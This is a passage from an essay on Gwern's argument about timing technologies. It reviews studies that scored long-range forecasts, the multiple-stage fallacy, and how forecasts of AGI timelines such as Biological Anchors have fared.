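To use a trend in this way, a forecaster has to know which prerequisite is missing and how much of it the technology needs. In 1970, the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported on a 1969 poll of his colleagues. According to Gwern, most of them expected what is now called artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work people do, in 10 to 100 years. Michie also reported "fair agreement that the chief obstacles are not hardware limitations".

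Gwern replies that the success of deep learning, the method behind most current AI, shows that hardware was a huge limitation and that the computers of the time were at least a million times too weak. Michie's research arguably had the same problem he saw in Charles Babbage's mechanical computer, which he said came at an "unripe time" because Victorian hardware wasn't up to it.

A millionfold improvement is about 20 doublings. At one doubling every two years, that takes 40 years. Starting in 1969, it would be complete in 2009, three years before deep learning's first famous success in recognising images. So someone who knew that a millionfold improvement was needed could have made a fairly good forecast. But the researchers of 1969 had no way of knowing this, and most of them were apparently looking elsewhere for the bottleneck.

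Their dates may still turn out to be right, since they cover a wide range, from 1979 to 2069. Experts were no closer to agreement a few years later. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes a separate 1972 poll in which 67 experts split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years for human-level intelligence.

Researchers also have a motive not to say that their technology is premature. Luckey remarks that nobody working on virtual reality wants to publish a paper concluding that it is useless for now and that they should all be out of a job for 20 years.

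### When to retry a failed idea

If nobody can tell when the time is right for a technology, somebody has to keep checking. Gwern compares this to the multi-armed bandit, a standard statistics problem named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and wants to win as much as possible over many plays. Good machines sometimes lose several times in a row, so the gambler shouldn't abandon one too quickly, but every play on a bad machine is a waste.

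Thompson sampling is a simple and effective strategy for this problem. The gambler picks each machine with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best. If machine A has a 70% chance of being the best, B 20% and C 10%, the gambler plays them in those proportions and revises the percentages after each result. If a machine keeps losing, the gambler plays it less often but never rules it out completely.

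Startups as a group look a bit like this. A new idea attracts a burst of companies, most of them fail, and after that only the occasional optimist tries again. Nobody is running the algorithm, and the optimists are often just overconfident, but their attempts serve the same purpose. The optimists also bear most of the losses, while customers get most of the benefit of a success.

Gwern suggests that an investment firm could keep a list of good ideas that had failed and fund new attempts at growing intervals. For online pizza delivery, it might wait 2.5 years, then 5, then 10, then 20. This limits the losses if the idea really is bad, since there are only four retries in 37.5 years.

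But it can waste a lot of time. If pizza delivery became workable in year 18, just after the third retry, the firm wouldn't find out until year 37. Lengthening the intervals between retries makes sense when each failure is evidence that the idea is bad. But if the idea failed because a prerequisite was missing, its chances improve with time. Gwern mentions "restless" bandits, in which the payouts change and the gambler has to keep checking at a low but steady rate. These seem closer to his account of technology. His other suggestion, to try again whenever computing costs fall tenfold, is better, at least where computing is the bottleneck.

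A failed attempt is also more useful if it shows what was missing. Gwern, following Michie, thinks Babbage should have aimed to prove that a programmable machine was possible and that slow mechanical parts were holding it back, so that others could have worked on faster parts.

### Scored forecasts

Gwern picked his cases from memory. A better test is to check forecasts that people wrote down in advance, ideally scoring whether the predicted development happened separately from whether the timing was right.

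In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, of the Hudson Institute think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) had eight experts grade the forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, lists the grades as "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?". A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was "Okay" or better, and about 45% met that standard. Kahn and Wiener had said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates, so they seem to have been hugely overconfident.

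The "Not Yet" grade could have separated errors of timing from errors of substance, but the 45% figure counts both "Not Yet" and "Oops" as misses. Even an average of "Not Yet" doesn't necessarily mean the judges thought a forecast was early, because half could have said "Okay" and the other half "Oops". Some of the misses don't look like good ideas that were merely early, since the worst-rated forecasts included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

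Kott and Perconti (2018) got a much better result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a war novel, and had ten senior US Army scientists grade them from 0 to 1. A technology counted if anyone in a developed country had demonstrated a complete system, put it on sale or begun to use it, even experimentally. The average grade was 0.76, and 81% of the forecasts scored at least 0.5. When Kott and Perconti instead counted every forecast that pointed to an active and advancing area of research, whether or not the system existed yet, 89% qualified.

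This last measure makes some allowance for late arrivals, but it is far too generous, since fusion power would have passed it for decades. The main score doesn't penalize forecasts that were too late, so a weapon that was ready in 2001 counts as a correct forecast for 2020. Kott and Perconti also left out vague statements and removed the forecasters' caveats, and they didn't count the technologies that nobody had predicted.

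The study that best separates the two kinds of error is Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*. She and her team checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents, all looking at least ten years ahead. They recorded whether each event had happened and, if so, when. A forecast succeeded if the event came within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a 20-year forecast could be off by six years. Her tables imply the following totals:

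| Outcome | Forecasts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Happened within the allowed time | 152 | 35% |
| Happened, but too early or too late | 96 | 22% |
| Not recorded as having happened | 187 | 43% |

About a third of the failures were therefore errors of timing, and the rest still hadn't come true when her team checked. Some of those may yet come true, but others can't, such as forecasts that something would stay the same until a given year. Only 128 of the forecasts were about technology, and 47 of those succeeded, so the proportions might differ for technology alone. But the table doesn't support the idea that forecasters are usually right about what is coming and wrong only about when.

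Its results also suggest that their timing was better than Gwern's account implies. Of the events that did happen, 61% came within the allowed time. In the three-path model, even a forecaster who knew all the probabilities would get the timing right to within such a window only about 22% of the time, so real events seem to be more predictable than the model implies. A twelve-year window may be narrow enough for a government planning its research, but it would be too wide to be much use to a startup founder like that of Pets.com.

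Mullins found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. Fye's earlier study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), found the same. But the size of an error can only be measured once the event has happened, so the comparison leaves out the most overoptimistic forecasts, those that have yet to come true.

Fye also concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. The later study didn't support this conclusion, which would have fit Gwern's account. Only about a third of the expert forecasts in that study had come true, whether on time or not, compared with two thirds of those based on quantitative trends. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, so the result may reflect that report more than experts in general.

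Accuracy varies most clearly by subject. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap, with average scores of 0.87 for information technologies and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and other physical systems. Albright attributes the success with computers to steady trends in capability and cost that were already visible in 1967. If that is right, timing is hard mainly where a technology's prerequisites don't follow a trend, or where nobody knows how far the trend must go before the technology becomes possible.

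All these figures depend heavily on how people worded and scored the forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found few lessons in such studies, because the forecasts were often vague, rarely came with probabilities and had no simple baseline for comparison. One forecast from 1964 predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. It could be judged to have come true in different decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. The records of famous futurists are no easier to use. Newspapers in 2014 praised Isaac Asimov's predictions from 50 years earlier, but Kott and Perconti knew of nobody who had scored them.

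More recent forecasts have been precise enough to check, and some proved badly wrong within a couple of years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares predictions for 2024 with the results. Specialists had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram, and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, had expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. Nobody can tell yet whether these forecasters were wrong about the technologies or only about the year.

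## What does the argument imply for AI timelines, and has it shaped the debate?

Gwern uses AI as an example twice in *Technology Forecasting* and gives no date for AGI either time. The first example is expert systems, programs that reason from rules written by people. Companies spent heavily on them in the 1980s and mostly gave up, because the rules were expensive to write and the programs failed on anything the rules didn't cover. Gwern asks whether AI had failed or only one approach to it. We now know it was only one approach, because neural networks, which learn from examples, led to today's AI.

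But researchers had been working on neural networks since the 1950s, so a forecaster in 1990 could easily have named them as the other path. The hard part was knowing that they would work with vastly more computing power, which Michie's colleagues had also missed.

The second example is an argument from complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Many important problems are NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every case without the work growing explosively. If each extra variable doubles the work, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more variables. Some people conclude that even a very advanced AI could hardly be more capable than a human, and so couldn't be dangerous.

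Gwern accepts the mathematics but rejects the conclusion. (The *'forecasting' directory* also lists a separate essay of his, "Complexity No Bar to AI", under 2014.) His general reply to impossibility proofs applies here, since the worst cases may never come up, an approximation may be good enough, and a small advantage can be worth a lot in a contest. For example, chess is provably intractable on a board of unlimited size, but a computer beat the world champion on the ordinary board in 1997.

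### Protein folding

Gwern's example is protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists wanted to predict the shape from the sequence. In the 1990s computer scientists proved that simplified versions of this problem are NP-hard. Gwern imagines a critic who concludes from this that nobody will ever solve the folding problem well.

In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins in a blind international contest about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The theorems are still true, but they concern the worst cases, and real proteins were never likely to be among those because they usually fold within seconds. AlphaFold also learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over several decades, and from comparisons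 between related proteins, so it didn't have to simulate the folding. It still does poorly on proteins that have no fixed shape, but this is a much narrower failure than the critic expected.

This clearly supports Gwern's argument, though perhaps not his skill as a forecaster, since he may have added the example late. It is also little help in predicting timing. The contest had run every two years since 1994, and progress was slow for much of that time. Someone who rejected the complexity argument in 2000 would have been right, but would have had no particular reason to pick 2020.

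If AGI also arrives as soon as any one path is ready, a forecast based on a single path will tend to be too late, but Gwern gives no way to estimate how late.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

People who expect AGI to take a long time sometimes list everything that has to happen first and multiply the probabilities. Yudkowsky thinks this usually goes wrong, and named the error the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at most a 50% chance of passing each, and so at most a 2% chance of winning. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. On Silver's numbers he then had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

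Part of the problem was a missing path, because Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to make the sixth unnecessary. The larger problem was that passing each stage was evidence that he would pass the next. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a candidate is strong and passes each stage with 90% probability, and an 80% chance that he is weak and passes each with 40% probability. His chance of passing the first stage is 50%, as in Silver's estimate. But a candidate who passes four stages is probably strong, and his chance of passing the fifth is 83%. Before the first stage, the chance of passing all six is 11%, about seven times the result of multiplying six 50%s.

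People also avoid extreme probabilities, so a forecaster who feels immodest saying "98%" can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages. Ten stages at 90% each give an overall probability of 35%, and ten at 80% give 11%.

Multiplying the probabilities is still valid. The chance that A, B and C all happen is exactly P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). The result is right if the goal requires all three and each probability assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. So anyone who accuses a forecast of the fallacy has to say which stage is unnecessary or which probability is wrong.

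### Ten stages to 0.4%

The best-known target of this accusation in the AI debate is Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), who wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. By transformative AGI they mean roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. This includes physical work, so it is a much higher bar than most definitions of AGI. They multiplied ten probabilities:

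| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in quantity | 60% |
| Companies massively expand production of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
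| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The first five come to about 1%, and the last five to 38%, for a total of 0.4%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had expected to be accused of a fallacy. They argued in the paper that they had allowed for parallel paths, and when they posted it for discussion as *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, they asked critics which alternatives they had missed. This is a fair challenge, and they seem to be right about some stages. The first stage, for instance, covers any algorithm that works. They also said their probabilities were conditional, and that their figure for chip production would have been far below 46% if they hadn't assumed success at the earlier stages.

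The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that they had still made the case "very unnecessarily conjunctive". He compared it to saying that the sum of five normally distributed numbers has a 1/2⁵ chance, about 3%, of being above its average, because each number has a 50% chance of being above its own. The real chance is 50%, since a high number can make up for a low one. Similarly, much better algorithms could make up for expensive chips, and a clever enough AI could manage with existing robots. Using conditional probabilities doesn't fix this, because the stages aren't all necessary. Christiano's argument seems stronger to me.

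Some of the probabilities weren't properly conditional either. One commenter pointed out that a 30% chance of derailment by war is reasonable while chip production is concentrated in Taiwan, but less so once production has expanded massively, as the fifth stage assumes. According to the reply, the estimate might indeed be too high for this reason.

The same commenter complained that the paper lists disasters that could derail AGI but no surprises that could put it back on track. He added three such surprises at 5% each, and the total rose from 0.4% to about 14%. This shows how fragile the 0.4% is, but the 14% is no more reliable, because nearly all of it comes from three figures he made up for the purpose. He also admitted that a world decades away from AGI would be hard to put back on track. His calculation is a small example of the opposite error, which *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse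 multiple-stage fallacy* describes.

Another commenter thought people had been too quick to call this a fallacy, since Yudkowsky's original post rested on two examples, and one of them, about cryonics, is still unresolved. Businesses often multiply the probabilities of each stage to estimate how many visitors to a website will buy something, and it works pretty well. But they have data on thousands of visitors at every stage, and nobody has comparable data for AGI.

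Christiano and the paper's defender did agree that the most important question was how much AI would speed up the development of better AI. If the speedup is large, the stages are not separate hurdles, because success at the first makes most of the others much easier.

### Biological Anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, known as Biological Anchors. She defined transformative AI as AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when developers would have that much. Her central estimate for its arrival was in the 2050s.

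Scott Alexander revisited Cotra's Bio Anchors report in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He found that Cotra was right about most of what her critics attacked. AI did improve mainly because companies built enormous data centres, and the improvement was fairly smooth. She also predicted fairly closely how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper. But the date she forecast now looks about twenty years too late.

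Alexander puts most of the blame on the estimated growth of effective compute. Forecasters use this measure of progress, which is the computation used to train a system, adjusted for better algorithms. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in his 2023 update of her model, expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Better algorithms were expected to cut the computation needed by a factor of 1.3 a year, but the actual factor was about 3.

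Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, so efficiency rose about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't aim directly at a target that nobody has reached. This adjustment made the forecast worse. According to Alexander, later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where people have already found most of the gains.

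A rough calculation shows why this matters so much. Alexander says that the model has to cross about twelve orders of magnitude, a trillionfold increase. *Takeoff speeds update*, which appears to be the reassessment of Davidson's model that he relies on, gives somewhat different growth rates, about 2.5-fold expected and 12-fold actual. At constant growth from 2020, the four rates give these dates:

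| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years for a trillionfold increase | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (expected, *Takeoff speeds update*) | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold (expected, Alexander) | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold (actual, Alexander) | 12 | 2032 |
| 12-fold (actual, *Takeoff speeds update*) | 11 | 2031 |

The actual models are more complicated but follow the same pattern. With the corrected inputs, Davidson's version moves from 2043 to about 2030. Errors about the amount of computation needed change the date less. If AGI takes a thousand times more computation than Cotra thought, it arrives only three years later at 10.7-fold annual growth.

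This is the clearest case in AI of what Gwern describes in *Timing Technology*, a forecaster who understood what was coming but got the date wrong. But "twenty years too late" compares one forecast with another. The 2030 figure also comes from a model, and it could be wrong for a reason nobody has noticed, as Cotra's was. A higher figure for algorithms in 2020 may also have produced a date so early that people would have adjusted something else to make it look respectable.

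Yudkowsky had criticised Cotra's report for a different reason. He expected researchers to discover new paradigms, so if the current one would take until the 2050s, another would probably produce AGI first. Alexander gives him credit for this. AGI could come before 2050 either because deep learning advanced quickly or because someone found an alternative, and so far it looks like the former. This is Gwern's reasoning applied to a date, and it was sound. But Yudkowsky gets credit even though the new paradigm he expected hasn't turned up, because a forecast that allows for either route is scored as correct whichever one happens.

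### If AI needs a new paradigm

Some AI researchers think large language models, the technology behind chatbots, will never become AGI. The deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun expects another kind of deep learning to produce it, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects deep learning combined with something else. People often infer from this that AGI must be far off. In May 2026 Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that this doesn't follow even if LeCun and Marcus are right.

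He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind language models, in 2017, nine years before he wrote. He therefore puts the median wait for an equally important advance at another nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance that it comes within five.

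These figures fit a simple formula. If something has lasted *a* years, the chance that it lasts at least *t* more years is *a*/(*a* + *t*). With *a* = 9 and *t* = 3, that is 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of a replacement within three years. But the formula also gives a 25% chance that the next advance comparable to the transformer takes more than 27 years, and that the next one comparable to deep learning takes more than 48. Alexander mentions only the chance that they come early. He is right that needing a new paradigm doesn't rule out AGI by 2030, but his rule also makes a date as late as 2060 quite possible.

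He has other reasons to expect a short wait. There are far more AI researchers than there used to be, and AI may soon do some of their work. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but most of that time went on scaling up, and the data centres now exist. If language models stop improving, he expects companies to try existing alternatives until one works. This is very close to Gwern's picture of stacked S-curves, and it has the same weakness, which is that the next curve may come late.

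### How forecasts of AI have scored

Forecasts of AGI can't be scored yet, but forecasts of AI progress can. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. An AI reached it in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress but expected too much of hydrogen and carbon capture, which is hard to explain if forecasters have one general bias.

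The forecasts for 2025 in Epoch AI's survey were more accurate, with most of the medians close to the results, but they were made only about a year ahead.

In "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more bullish than most, but he still predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

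There is a little evidence that people underrate AI because they overlook alternative paths, but Cotra's main error was about the speed of a path she had correctly identified. Many of the other errors may have been too. The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters already expected rapid progress, had to revise its estimates in 2026 because AI was getting better at programming faster than they had thought, even though they were watching that trend closely. The evidence for overlooked paths comes from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with models that reason at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success. Anyone who extended the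 earlier trend would have predicted progress that was too slow because a new method arrived.

AI forecasters have also expected progress too early. In 2017 Christiano thought the public would be able to hail a self-driving taxi in 10 to 20 American cities by mid-2023. By his own count, the number was zero or one.

### Who cites the essay

The clearest sign of influence comes from people who disagree with Gwern's optimism. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite *Technology Forecasting*, call it excellent, and summarise its argument that a technology can succeed by paths nobody has thought of. They reply that there are also obstacles nobody has thought of, a good point that the long delay to self-driving cars supports.

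One paper on AI timelines, which put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%, certainly engaged with Gwern's essay. There is little other evidence that the essay shaped the debate. Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography lists it and reproduces the abstract, but that shows little more than that someone in the field thought it worth recording.

Yudkowsky's and Alexander's arguments closely resemble Gwern's, but neither Arbital's page on the multiple-stage fallacy nor Alexander's two posts mention his essay. All three men have written for the same online community for years, so the idea could easily have passed between them without a citation. Each could also have thought of it himself, since it isn't a hard idea to have. Gwern's better-known contribution to the AI debate is probably his 2020 essay "The Scaling Hypothesis", in which he bet on one path, arguing that neural networks would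 keep gaining new abilities as developers made them larger.
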